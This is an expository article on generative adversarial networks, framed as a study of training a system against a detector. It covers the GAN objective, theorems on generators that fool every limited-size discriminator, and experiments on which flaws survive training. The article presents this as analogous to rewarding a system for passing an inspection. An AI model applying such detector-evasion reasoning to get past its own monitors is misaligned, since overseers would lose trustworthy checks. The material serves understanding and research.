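# Generative adversarial networks as a case of training against a detector

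## How a GAN is trained to fool a detector

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system that produces new images resembling a given collection of real ones. It consists of two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights so that it separates real from generated images more reliably, and the generator's weights so that its images score higher. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced the method in 2014. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

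The discriminator is thus a detector of fakes, and its scores determine every change to the generator during training. Once training ends, users normally keep only the generator. Other researchers have since built separate detectors for the finished images, so there is now a long record of how training against one detector affects the results of others. This record is relevant to a more general claim that rewarding a system for passing an inspection works much like having an adversary design it to look harmless.

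### The objective

Write x for a real image, z for a list of random numbers, G(z) for the image that the generator makes from them, and D(·) for the discriminator's score. The 2014 method sets up a game over a single quantity:

min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, taken over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Suppose the discriminator gives a photograph 0.9 and a generated image 0.2. The value is then log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.2), or about −0.33. A perfect discriminator would reach 0, and one that gave every image 0.5 would get 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it.

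The first term does not contain G, so real photographs are not used directly to update the generator. The generator learns about them only through the discriminator.

### One round of training

Training alternates between the two networks, usually for many thousands of rounds. In its turn, the discriminator is trained like an ordinary classifier. The program draws a small batch each of real and generated images, labels the real ones 1 and the generated ones 0, and adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to move its scores towards those labels.

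The generator's turn is less ordinary. Google's *The Generator*, a teaching page, breaks it into six steps:

1. Draw random numbers.
2. Run them through the generator to get an image.
3. Run the image through the discriminator to get a score.
4. Compute a loss, which is high when the score points to a fake.
5. Trace the loss back through the discriminator and then through the generator, to find how each weight contributed to it.
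6. Change the generator's weights only, and leave the discriminator as it is.

The number of training steps for each network is a practical choice. In late 2016, Goodfellow advised one step for each, though many others recommended extra steps for one of the two.

Step 5 is the heart of the method. It computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the effect on the score of a small change in each weight. The calculation splits into two factors:

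effect of a weight on the score = sum over pixels of (effect of the pixel on the score) × (effect of the weight on the pixel)

The first factor comes entirely from the discriminator. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 values, and the discriminator's weights determine how much the score would change if each value were slightly larger. The generator therefore gets a correction for every pixel, computed from the internals of the detector it has to pass. A forger who heard only "accepted" or "rejected" would have to guess what had given the forgery away. If the discriminator's score does not respond to some regularity in the generated images, the first factor is zero for changes to that regularity, and nothing in training pushes the generator to remove it.

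Although the two networks are called "adversarial", Goodfellow pointed out that one can equally describe them as cooperating, with the discriminator more like a teacher than an opponent, because it gives the generator what it has learned about how real and generated images differ. A forensic examiner who wanted to keep catching forgeries would not share such information with forgers.

Early in training, the generated images are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them, which leaves a generator trained to minimize log(1 − D) with almost no gradient. If the score D is a logistic function of the discriminator's raw output, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that output is −D, so at a score of 0.01 its magnitude is only 0.01. Goodfellow's solution is to have the generator maximize log D instead. The slope is then 1 − D, or 0.99 at the same score, so it is largest when the discriminator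 gives the generated images low scores.

### The best possible discriminator

For a fixed generator, one can work out what the ideal discriminator would do. Let p_data(x) be the probability of an image x among real images and p_g(x) its probability among generated ones. That image contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

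D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If a certain kind of image is three times as common among photographs as in the generator's output, the best score for it is 0.75. The formula assumes that the discriminator receives real and generated images equally often, as it does in training. It also implies that a good discriminator has learned the ratio between the two probabilities for every image, and therefore which images the generator produces too often or too rarely.

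Ideally, training ends with the generator's distribution equal to the real one. D* is then one half for every image, and the objective is −1.39, the value computed above for a discriminator that cannot tell real images from generated ones. No other detector could do better than guess either, because the two distributions are identical. When the distributions differ, the best achievable accuracy depends on the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. On a test with equal numbers of real and generated images, that accuracy is one half plus half the distance, so a distance of 0.4 allows 70%.

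Training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium in practice. Goodfellow noted that the convergence proof does not apply to real training, because it assumes both players can change freely as functions, while real training changes the weights of particular networks. A real discriminator also has limited capacity, so it can give a score of one half even when the two distributions differ.

GANs also have a reputation for breaking down in training. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue that this reputation did lasting harm to GAN research. One failure they address is mode collapse, in which the generator makes only some of the kinds of image in the real collection. They trained small GANs on a dataset with 1,000 known kinds. With the classic loss, stabilized by two penalties on the discriminator, the generator covered 693 of them. With a loss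 that scores each generated image relative to a real one, it covered all 1,000. They argue that the classic loss rewards the generator for moving every fake just past a single dividing line between real and generated images, which it can do without reproducing the variety of the real ones.

### Detectors inside and outside the loop

An in-loop detector is one whose verdict helps to train the generator, and the discriminator is the standard case. A held-out detector plays no part in the generator's training, so no gradient ever runs from it back into the generator. It may well have learned from many thousands of the generator's finished images, though.

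*Transfer of fooling* is easy to confuse with *detector generalization*. Fooling transfers when images made to pass an in-loop detector also pass a held-out one. A detector generalizes when it is trained on one generator's images and also catches another's. In the classic test of generalization, *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier to separate real images from those of a single GAN, ProGAN, and tested it on images from 11 generators. On a scale where chance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%, the plainest version of their detector scored 96.3% on StyleGAN, whose structure resembles ProGAN's, but only 72.2% on BigGAN.

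The lower figure could mean that learning to fool its own discriminator made BigGAN better at fooling detectors in general. It could equally mean that BigGAN leaves different traces from ProGAN, and that the detector, trained only on ProGAN, failed to generalize to them. Training a new detector on BigGAN's own images can separate the two explanations. If the new detector identifies those images easily, BigGAN's training did not make them pass as real to outside detectors in general.

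### Accuracy, average precision and FID

Accuracy is the share of images that a detector labels correctly. It depends on a threshold, the score above which the detector labels an image fake. Average precision (AP), the measure used for the figures just given, doesn't depend on a threshold because it measures only how well the detector ranks images from most to least suspicious. For example, a detector might rank two fakes and two photographs in the order fake, photograph, fake, photograph. At the first fake, all the images so far are fakes (100%); at the second, two of the three are (67%). The AP is the mean of these two percentages, about 83%.

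Accuracy and AP can disagree badly. Suppose a detector gives every fake a score of 0.4 and every photograph 0.1. Its AP is 100% because it ranks every fake above every photograph, but with the threshold at 0.5 it calls everything real, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%. Reporting only accuracy may therefore make a detector seem unable to distinguish fakes from photographs when it is only miscalibrated, and reporting only AP may hide that nobody knows where to set the threshold. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), which searched for generated faces among Twitter profile pictures, had to choose a threshold for a population with far more real images than fakes. The threshold that best balanced missed fakes against false alarms was 0.99. If one picture in a thousand is fake, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises about ten false alarms for every fake in the collection,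 even if it performs well on a test that is half fakes.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures the generator and not a detector. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. They passed real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, a network already trained to recognize objects, and recorded the values in one of its last layers. For each collection they computed the mean m of these values and their covariance C, which captures how the values spread and vary together. With a subscript w for the real images,

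FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real images averaged 5 on the feature with a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better. Heusel and colleagues found that the number rose steadily as they added noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of faces, and they printed samples of generated faces with FIDs from 500 down to 3.

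According to Lee and Kim's *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), FID remains the de facto standard. But it compares whole collections of images, using only the mean and covariance of their features in one network, Inception. In one case Lee and Kim discuss, running an image generator for more steps made the FID worse, even though a model of human preference scored the individual images higher. FID is an even weaker guide to whether a detector can catch generated images. A flaw that barely changes Inception's features barely changes the FID, yet a detector that looks for that flaw could catch every image.

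### The frequency spectrum

Many of the flaws that detectors rely on are easiest to find in an image's frequency spectrum, which describes how much of the image's variation is coarse and how much is fine. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as those across a plain background, and high frequencies are rapid ones, such as edges and texture. The scale runs from zero, which is the image's average brightness, to the fastest alternation the pixel grid can represent.

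Take two rows of four pixels, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255:

- 104, 104, 96, 96
- 104, 96, 104, 96

Both rows contain the same four values and average 100. In the top row, the brightness swings slowly once from light to dark, and the component at the highest frequency is zero. In the bottom row, the brightness alternates between light and dark at every pixel, so all the variation is at the highest frequency, with a strength of 4. If the bottom pattern filled a whole image, it would look close to flat grey to a person at normal viewing size, but it would appear in the spectrum as a single sharp spike.

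For a full image, the calculation is done both horizontally and vertically. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, square the strength of each component and average over all orientations, which gives a single curve from coarse detail to fine. In natural images the values fall so steeply that *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) plots them on a logarithmic scale to make the fine end visible. Excess strength at the fine end can be large compared with what photographs contain at those frequencies and still barely change what a viewer sees. Schwarz and colleagues reported that the spectrum alone was enough to distinguish images made by GANs of that time from real ones.

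A surplus of this kind is an artifact, a visible or invisible regularity in generated images that real images lack. An artifact pattern specific enough to identify the generator that made the image is called a fingerprint.

### What GANs have been used for

In 2016, Goodfellow listed uses for GANs that included sharpening low-resolution pictures, turning aerial photographs into maps, and converting a few scribbled lines into a realistic landscape in a drawing program. The best-known products of the following years were synthetic faces, especially those from the StyleGAN series. Forensic researchers mostly tested generators from this period, up to about 2021.

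Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have since replaced GANs as the dominant image generators (Mao, Wang and colleagues, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, 2026). Diffusion training is more stable and captures more of the variety in the data. GANs are still faster, since they make an image in one pass, while the original diffusion method took 1,000. GAN research continues, and in January 2025 Huang and colleagues published a simplified design that beat StyleGAN2 on a standard set of faces, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78. But GANs now have a narrower role, such as making synthetic embryo images where real ones are scarce, which *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) does with Huang and colleagues' design. Developers of diffusion models also use discriminators to compress a slow generator into one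 that needs only a step or two.

The older face and object generators remain the best-documented case because so many people who did not build them have examined their output. The first question for that work is whether images from a generator trained to fool its discriminator also fool detectors that were not used in training. The second is what remains detectable when they do not, and why training failed to remove it.

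## What theory says about fooling a limited detector

A generator that fools its discriminator has fooled one detector with a particular structure and a limited number of weights. Other detectors might still catch its images, depending on how much the images differ from photographs and how much of that difference each detector can pick up. Mathematicians learned a lot about both, mostly between 2017 and 2022. Their results describe what can happen in principle, so experiments are needed to show what real training achieves.

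### The best possible detector

Suppose half the faces in a collection of portraits have no earrings and half have a matching pair. A generator trained on this collection produces the right share of faces without earrings, but a tenth of its faces have two different earrings.

| Type of image | Share of real images | Share of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No earrings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Matching earrings | 0.5 | 0.4 |
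| 3. Mismatched earrings | 0 | 0.1 |

Assume that earrings are the only clue, so real and generated images of the same type are otherwise alike. "Mismatched earrings" has probability 0.1 among generated images and 0 among real ones. No event differs more in probability between the two distributions, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. For a table like this one, you can also calculate TV by adding up the absolute differences between the two columns (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) and halving the sum.

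TV fixes the best possible accuracy for a simple reason. Any detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts amounts to a choice of a set A of images to call fake. On a test with equal numbers of real and generated images, it is right about the generated images inside A and the real images outside it:

accuracy = ½ p_g(A) + ½ [1 − p_data(A)] = ½ + ½ [p_g(A) − p_data(A)]

The last bracket is the difference between one event's probabilities under the two distributions. The largest value it can take is TV, by definition, so the best accuracy is ½ + TV/2. In the example, the best detector calls an image fake only if the earrings don't match. It gets every real image and a tenth of the generated ones right, so its accuracy is 55%.

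*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on AI-written text, expresses the same limit as an error rate, with ½(1 − TV) as the smallest average error any detector can achieve. For generated images, *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) uses a closely related inequality, in which the share of fakes a detector catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of real photographs can catch at most 11% of the fakes. More training data or a larger network can bring a detector closer to these limits but cannot move it past them.

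### A detector with a blind spot

Now suppose that the discriminator can't distinguish matching earrings from mismatched ones, perhaps because it examines small patches of the face and never compares the two sides. It detects only whether a face has earrings. Half of the real faces and half of the generated ones have them, so its accuracy is 50% and its gradient doesn't change the generator.

The discriminator's accuracy would stay at 50% even if every generated pair of earrings were mismatched. The generated shares would then be 0.5, 0 and 0.5, TV would be 0.5, and the best possible detector would be 75% accurate. A discriminator at chance therefore puts no limit on how easily a detector that compares the two ears could spot the flaw. A held-out detector with the same blind spot would do no better than the discriminator, however well its developers trained it.

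### Several images from one source

A clue that is weak in one image can be strong across many. In the original example, each generated image has a 10% chance of showing mismatched earrings. The chance that fifty independent generated images contain no mismatched pair is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. A detector that rejects any set with a mismatched pair would catch about 99.5% of generated sets and never reject a set of photographs. The discriminator with the blind spot gains nothing from the extra images, because generated and real sets look as alike to it as single generated and real images do.

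More generally, according to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), the TV between sets of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as the sets grow, so detection can become reliable even when single items are nearly indistinguishable. The paper's motivating example is a Twitter account that may belong to a person or a bot. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states that the number of samples needed is at most proportional to 1/TV², or roughly a hundred for a TV of 0.1. The earring example needs fewer because real faces in it never have mismatched earrings, so one mismatched pair is enough to show that the images are generated. All of this assumes that the images are independent and come from one source, which isn't true of an account that mixes photographs with generated pictures.

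GAN developers can use the same effect during training. To prevent mode collapse, *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) changed the discriminator so that it gives a single score to several images at once, all real or all generated. A lack of variety is easier to detect in a set than in a single image. In a toy test with 25 clusters of points, a generator trained against a discriminator that judged pairs covered all 25.

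### A finite list that passes every small discriminator

The discriminator in the earring example had one blind spot. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that every discriminator of limited size has blind spots large enough to hide a severe lack of variety, and that the same set of images can exploit all of them at once.

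They began by defining a distance that counts only what such discriminators can register. Take all the discriminators with a given structure and n weights. The *neural net distance* between two distributions of images is the largest gap that any of these discriminators can produce between its average score on one and its average score on the other:

d(real, generated) = max over D of | average of D on real images − average of D on generated images |

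If D could be any function with values between 0 and 1, this quantity would be the total variation distance. When D has only n weights, the quantity can be far smaller.

Now consider a crude generator. It holds a fixed list of m images, drawn at random from the real distribution, and outputs one of them each time. Arora and colleagues showed that its neural net distance from the real distribution is almost certainly at most ε once m reaches roughly

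n log n / ε²

up to a constant and some terms that depend on how smoothly the discriminator's score changes with its weights. With ε at 0.1, no setting of the n weights gives an accuracy above 55%, if the score serves as the probability of calling an image real. Yet the real distribution may contain endlessly many different images, in which case a new photograph will practically never match an entry on the list. TV is then 1, and a detector that had stored the list could identify every generated image.

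The proof is a counting argument. For a single discriminator fixed in advance, the average score on a list of m randomly drawn real images will usually be close to the average over all real images, just as a poll of a random sample usually comes close to the whole population. The chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as m grows. But one list has to work for infinitely many discriminators. Because a small change in the weights changes the scores only slightly, it is enough to check a fine grid of weight settings. The number of grid points is exponential in about n log n. When m is large enough, the chance of a large error for one discriminator is tiny even after it is multiplied by the number of grid points, so almost any list of that length works against all the discriminators.

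The guarantee covers every setting of the weights, so every detector with the discriminator's structure would be fooled, including a held-out one trained on different data. A larger detector may not be fooled. Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of weights.

The finite list can still be large. For a discriminator with a million weights and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to about 1.4 billion images, ignoring the constant. The bound's growth rate matters more than its size, because the list needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of weights, while the number of distinct kinds of image may be exponential in the number of pixels.

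Arora and colleagues also showed that the training game can have a near-equilibrium in which the generator wins. They combined many generators into one larger network that picks one of them at random for each image. With on the order of n² weights, up to logarithmic factors, this network leaves a discriminator with n weights little better option than to give every image a score of one half. They stressed that ordinary training may not find this equilibrium. They also speculated that if the brain's visual cortex behaves like a network of moderate size, a generator that fools all such networks would look realistic to people too, even if it had not learned the real distribution.

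### The birthday test

The theorem points to a flaw, repetition, that an outsider can look for in a finished generator. Nobody can list all the images a generator can make, but Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found a way to estimate their number from a few hundred samples.

The test relies on the birthday paradox. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above one half, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a generator makes N images with equal probability, a sample of M images contains a duplicate with probability about 1 − exp(−M²/2N), so duplicates become likely once M is around the square root of N. The test draws a sample, uses a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and has a person check those pairs for near-duplicates. If samples of M images often contain near-duplicates, the generator's effective variety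 is about M² images or fewer.

Arora and Zhang ran the test on GANs of the time trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, an early and widely used design, a sample of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests DCGAN could produce no more than about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the number of training photographs. ALI, which also trains a network to turn images back into random numbers, needed samples of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests about a million distinct faces. For comparison, Arora and Zhang noted that most people know several thousand others and find no lookalikes among them except twins.

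Results varied much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With the best generator then available, a sample of 50 images contained a duplicate more than half the time for cars and frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships took 500. Squaring these figures gives estimates from 2,500 to 250,000 distinct images. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generator was not simply memorizing. This fits the theory, which does not require the images on a short list to be training images.

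Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes, the largest with about 64 times the capacity of the smallest. The estimated variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. The theorem permits roughly this growth. However, they called the experiment a crude first test, and a larger discriminator could improve variety for other reasons.

The estimates relied on people to decide what counted as a duplicate, and the method worked poorly on blurred or noisy images. It also assumes that the generator produces different images with fairly even probabilities. A generator that produced one particular image 10% of the time would probably repeat it within 20 samples, even if its other outputs never repeated. Arora and Zhang replied that such unevenness is itself a failure to learn the distribution.

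Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved in the 2018 version of *Do GANs learn the distribution?* that ALI's training objective cannot rule out serious mode collapse either, although ALI's better result had raised the hope that its design solved the problem.

### Generators that no feasible detector can catch

A discriminator large enough to store the list would defeat the crude generator of the 2017 theorem. But *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that even a discriminator much larger than the generator doesn't guarantee that the generator learns the target distribution.

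Their argument relies on an assumption from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from truly random bits. It is *local* if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, such as five, however long the seed is. Chen and colleagues assumed that local pseudorandom generators exist whose output length is the seed length raised to some power above 1. They also assumed that no test of polynomial size, one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed length, can tell the output from random bits more than negligibly better than by guessing. Nobody has proved this, but in 2022 it was a standard assumption, and researchers had shown that several broad families of algorithms cannot break the leading candidate, which Oded Goldreich proposed.

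Under that assumption, the theorem applies to any target distribution that a simple neural network can produce and that is too varied for a limited number of points to approximate. For each such target there is a generator with these properties:

- It is an ordinary neural network of polynomial size, with a fixed number of layers.
- No discriminator network of polynomial size, depth and smoothness can tell its output from the target, except with an advantage smaller than one over any polynomial.
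- Its output nevertheless stays at least a constant distance from the target.

The distance in the last point is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it doesn't shrink as the networks grow.

A generator with a 50-bit seed has at most 2⁵⁰ different outputs. If each output is 200 bits long, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, and the generator can produce at most about one in 10⁴⁵ of them, so its distribution is far from uniform. A detector with unlimited time could try every seed and almost always be right, but the number of seeds doubles with each bit added to the seed. Anyone who already has the seed can quickly confirm that a string came from the generator.

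To turn bits into something like images, Chen and colleagues combined groups of output bits into numbers between 0 and 1 and fed these into the network that produces the target distribution. They also added a layer at the front that turns the usual bell-curve random inputs into near-bits. If a discriminator of polynomial size could distinguish the result from the target, it could be converted into a test that breaks the pseudorandom generator, which contradicts the assumption.

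Chen and colleagues tried the bit version in a small experiment, using Goldreich's candidate to turn 50-bit seeds into 200-bit outputs, with each output bit depending on five seed bits. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers, to separate the outputs from truly random strings. On new strings, the loss of all four stayed above what a discriminator would get by always answering one half, so none had learned anything useful. As they acknowledged, this can't rule out a better discriminator that training failed to find. The experiment also involved no images.

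Their companion result concerns how hard it is to prove such a claim without the cryptographic assumption. Suppose someone constructed an explicit generator whose output was only modestly longer than its input, and proved that it fools all discriminators with a fixed number of layers and a size slightly more than proportional to the output length. The proof would also show that a certain explicit problem is hard for threshold circuits, which are simple relatives of neural networks. That would settle the major open question in complexity theory of whether threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers are strictly weaker than another standard class (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). The best general lower bound for these circuits had not improved in more than two decades. Proving that all detectors of even modest size must fail on a generator therefore appears to be very hard, although tests can show that particular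 detectors fail.

Chen and colleagues built their generator by hand from a cryptographic component, so its existence doesn't show that training would produce one. They considered it quite unlikely that ordinary GAN training would, and suggested that the training process might steer generators away from such cases. They also questioned whether the Wasserstein distance is the right standard, since output that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from real data should work equally well in any polynomial-time application.

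### Discriminators matched to the generator

The negative results allow the generator to be almost any network of suitable size. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, had already shown that stronger guarantees are possible if one restricts the generator and designs the discriminator to suit it.

A weak discriminator misses mode collapse, but one powerful enough to measure Wasserstein distance in full would find a large gap even for a perfect generator, because in high dimensions two modest-sized samples from the same distribution are far apart by that measure. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes the same tension. Discriminators must be rich enough to separate any two different distributions, yet limited enough that their results on a sample carry over to the whole population. A discriminator can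 meet the first requirement and still detect only a minute gap between very different distributions, which is how the generators in the earlier theorems go undetected.

Bai and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker requirement, which they call *restricted approximability*. The discriminators need only separate the real distribution from those that a particular class of generators can produce, and within that class the gap they measure must rise and fall with the Wasserstein distance. If a generator in that class drove the gap close to zero, its distribution would have to be close to the real one and could not omit a significant part of it.

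For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, single-layer discriminators are enough. The most instructive case is a generator that can be run backwards to recover the random numbers from the image. A network about as large as the generator can then compute the probability of any image, so a discriminator only a layer or two deeper can compare an image's probabilities under two such generators, which is the comparison an ideal discriminator relies on. The number of training images required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Bai and colleagues proved a weaker version for generators that turn a short list of random numbers into a larger image and never produce the same image from two different lists. Such generators are a more realistic model for photographs.

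These guarantees are consistent with the cryptographic result. Bai and colleagues noted that the generator must be restricted in some way, because arbitrary networks can probably implement pseudorandom functions. Their main theorems also assume that some generator in the class can reproduce the real distribution exactly. This is doubtful for reversible generators of photographs, and Bai and colleagues took the evidence to suggest that no reversible network generates real image data.

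They ran small experiments with points on a circle and on a spiral, using standard networks that their theorems did not cover. The gap measured by a freshly trained discriminator closely followed the true distance between the generated and real distributions, and after 10,000 rounds the generators had learned both shapes well. They therefore conjectured that real GANs lack variety more because training stops short of the optimum than because discriminators are limited in what they can detect. They noted that a well-trained new discriminator can often tell a GAN's output from the data, which should not happen if training had fully succeeded.

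### Which outcomes the theory permits

A generator that fools detectors of one size may not fool a larger one at all. By repeating a long enough list of images, a generator can keep every discriminator of a given size near chance, but a detector large enough to store the list can detect every generated image.

Partial transfer requires only that two detectors' blind spots overlap. In the earring example, suppose a held-out detector compares the two ears, but hair covers one ear in half the images with mismatched earrings. This detector would score 52.5%, compared with 50% for the discriminator and 55% for the best possible detector.

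Transfer can also be complete. This happens when the generated distribution matches the real one, but if the cryptographic assumption holds, a generator can also fool every detector of polynomial size without matching it. A discriminator at chance is therefore weak evidence that held-out detectors will fail, and even if every available detector failed, the generated images might still be distributed very differently from real ones.

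## Experiments inside GAN training: which flaws the discriminator lets through

Most of the theory concerns generators whose discriminators do no better than chance, but real generators seldom reach that point. When a held-out detector catches a GAN's images, the GAN may never have fooled its own discriminator either. In that case, the detector's success is poor evidence about whether images that fool one detector also fool others.

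### The generator's record against its own discriminator

In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) tested whether a discriminator still holds useful information after training ends. They generated many images and used the discriminator's output to decide which to keep.

Their rule follows from the formula for the ideal discriminator's score, D*(x). If l(x) is the raw output before the logistic function turns it into a score, solving that formula for the ratio of an image's probabilities among real and generated images gives

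p_data(x) / p_g(x) = e^l(x)

If M is the largest value of this ratio, the filter keeps each image with probability e^l(x) / M. In the earring example, the ratio is 1 for faces without earrings, 1.25 for matching earrings and 0 for mismatched ones, so M is 1.25. The filter keeps 80% of the faces without earrings, all the faces with matching earrings and none with mismatched ones. The remaining faces split evenly between no earrings and matching earrings, as in the real collection. An ideal discriminator would therefore completely correct this generator's output by discarding a fifth of its images.

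If training had reached equilibrium, every ratio would be 1 and the filter would change nothing, but in practice it helped. In a toy test with 25 clusters, it raised the share of generated points that fell close to a cluster from 70% to 90%, without losing any clusters. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many classes, Azadi and colleagues applied it to an improved version of SAGAN, then the leading design for that task, and the FID fell from 14.79 to 13.57.

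However, they modified both discriminators after GAN training. They trained the toy discriminator further and gave the ImageNet one an extra layer, which they trained on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. They also had to relax the rule, because the original version gave almost 99% of the images less than one chance in 10,000 of being kept. Still, the added layer can only recombine what the layers below it already compute, so the ImageNet discriminator had evidently learned to register differences that the generator had not removed.

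Azadi and colleagues suggested several reasons why this information had not reached the generator. Real networks don't satisfy the assumptions of the convergence proof, producing a distribution may be harder than detecting a failure to produce it, and developers may stop training too early. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists five later sampling methods for GANs that followed this approach.

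A discriminator can also separate real from generated images without finding any flaw in the generated ones. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on collections of different sizes and recorded the discriminator's raw outputs throughout. The outputs for real and generated images overlapped at first but later separated, and image quality began to fall at about the point where too little overlap remained. Both happened sooner with smaller collections. The discriminator increasingly gave photographs kept out of training the same outputs as generated images, which means that it was recognizing the particular photographs it had trained on.

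One of their measures of this memorization compares average raw outputs:

r = (training photographs − new photographs) / (training photographs − generated images)

If the average scores are 2 for training photographs, −1 for new ones and −2 for generated images, r is 3/4. Only a quarter of the gap between training photographs and generated images reflects a difference between generated images and photographs in general. A held-out detector cannot use the rest, so the images may be hard to detect even when the gap in the discriminator's scores is large.

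To limit memorization, Karras and colleagues randomly distorted every image before it reached the discriminator, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. They increased the distortion whenever the discriminator became too confident about its training photographs. Their target corresponds to a discriminator that scores about 80% of those photographs above one half, so the discriminator did better than chance even in training that they considered healthy. *Deceive D* (2021) went further and presented some generated images to the discriminator as real, purely to lower its confidence. A 2025 survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, still covers adaptive distortion as a remedy for memorization. Wang and colleagues noted that GANs do not reach equilibrium in practice.

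### Why a flaw can survive training

Since the generator learns only through the discriminator's gradient, a flaw can survive in three ways:

- **Unseen:** the score does not respond to the flaw at all.
- **Too faint:** the score responds so weakly that larger errors dominate every update.
- **Hard to remove:** the score responds clearly, but any small change to the generator's weights that reduces the flaw makes something else worse, or the generator's structure rules out a full repair.

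How easily an outside detector can find a flaw depends on why the flaw survived training. A flaw the discriminator cannot detect may be obvious to a detector without the same blind spot. A faint flaw becomes easy to find once a detector amplifies the right signal. If a flaw survived only because it was hard for the generator to remove, even the discriminator that trained the generator may be able to find it.

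### Flaws that the discriminator does not see

The clearest evidence on unseen flaws comes from researchers who deliberately made the discriminator ignore certain differences between images. One earlier method against memorization trained the discriminator to give an image and a distorted copy the same score. Karras and colleagues tested it with distortions that shifted the image slightly sideways or up and down. The discriminator learned to ignore position, so the generator was not penalized for getting it wrong and began to produce faces in shifted positions, although the training photographs were carefully aligned. The average of 10,000 generated faces was much blurrier than the average of the training photographs.

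Their own method can fail in the same way if it distorts images too often. In one experiment, they rotated each image by a random multiple of 90 degrees, including zero, with probability p. At p = 1, the discriminator receives upright and upside-down pictures equally often whatever the generator does, so the generator settles on an orientation at random. At p = 0.8, upright photographs stay upright 40% of the time and end up in each of the other three orientations 20% of the time, so the generator can match those proportions only by making upright pictures.

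In principle, the discriminator has enough information to identify the correct orientation at any p below 1. In the experiments, however, generated pictures were reliably upright only while p stayed below about 0.85. At p = 0.9, the correct orientation still has a share of 32.5%, against 22.5% for each of the others, but this difference was no longer reliably enough to keep generated pictures upright. The discriminator can therefore miss a flaw in practice well before the information needed to detect it has disappeared.

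A discriminator can also stop detecting a flaw that it once detected. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, trained a network to make computer-drawn pictures of eyes look like photographs. They wanted realistic pictures with known gaze directions to train software that estimates where a person is looking. Their network starts from a drawing instead of random numbers, but the discriminator is still trained to distinguish the network's output from real images.

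In ordinary GAN training, the discriminator trains only on the latest generated images. Shrivastava and colleagues warned that the generator might then reintroduce artifacts that the discriminator had stopped detecting. They therefore kept a store of earlier generated images and drew half of the generated images in each batch from it. After every round, they replaced random images in the store with some of the newest ones.

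Without the store, the pictures had obvious artifacts, especially around the corners of the eyes. Software trained on them misjudged gaze direction by 12.2 degrees on average, compared with 7.8 degrees when the store was in use. The original drawings gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so adversarial training without the store made the pictures less useful. These results are consistent with the discriminator forgetting, but they don't test that directly. The researchers did not track a particular artifact as it disappeared and returned, and a store of older images might steady training for other reasons.

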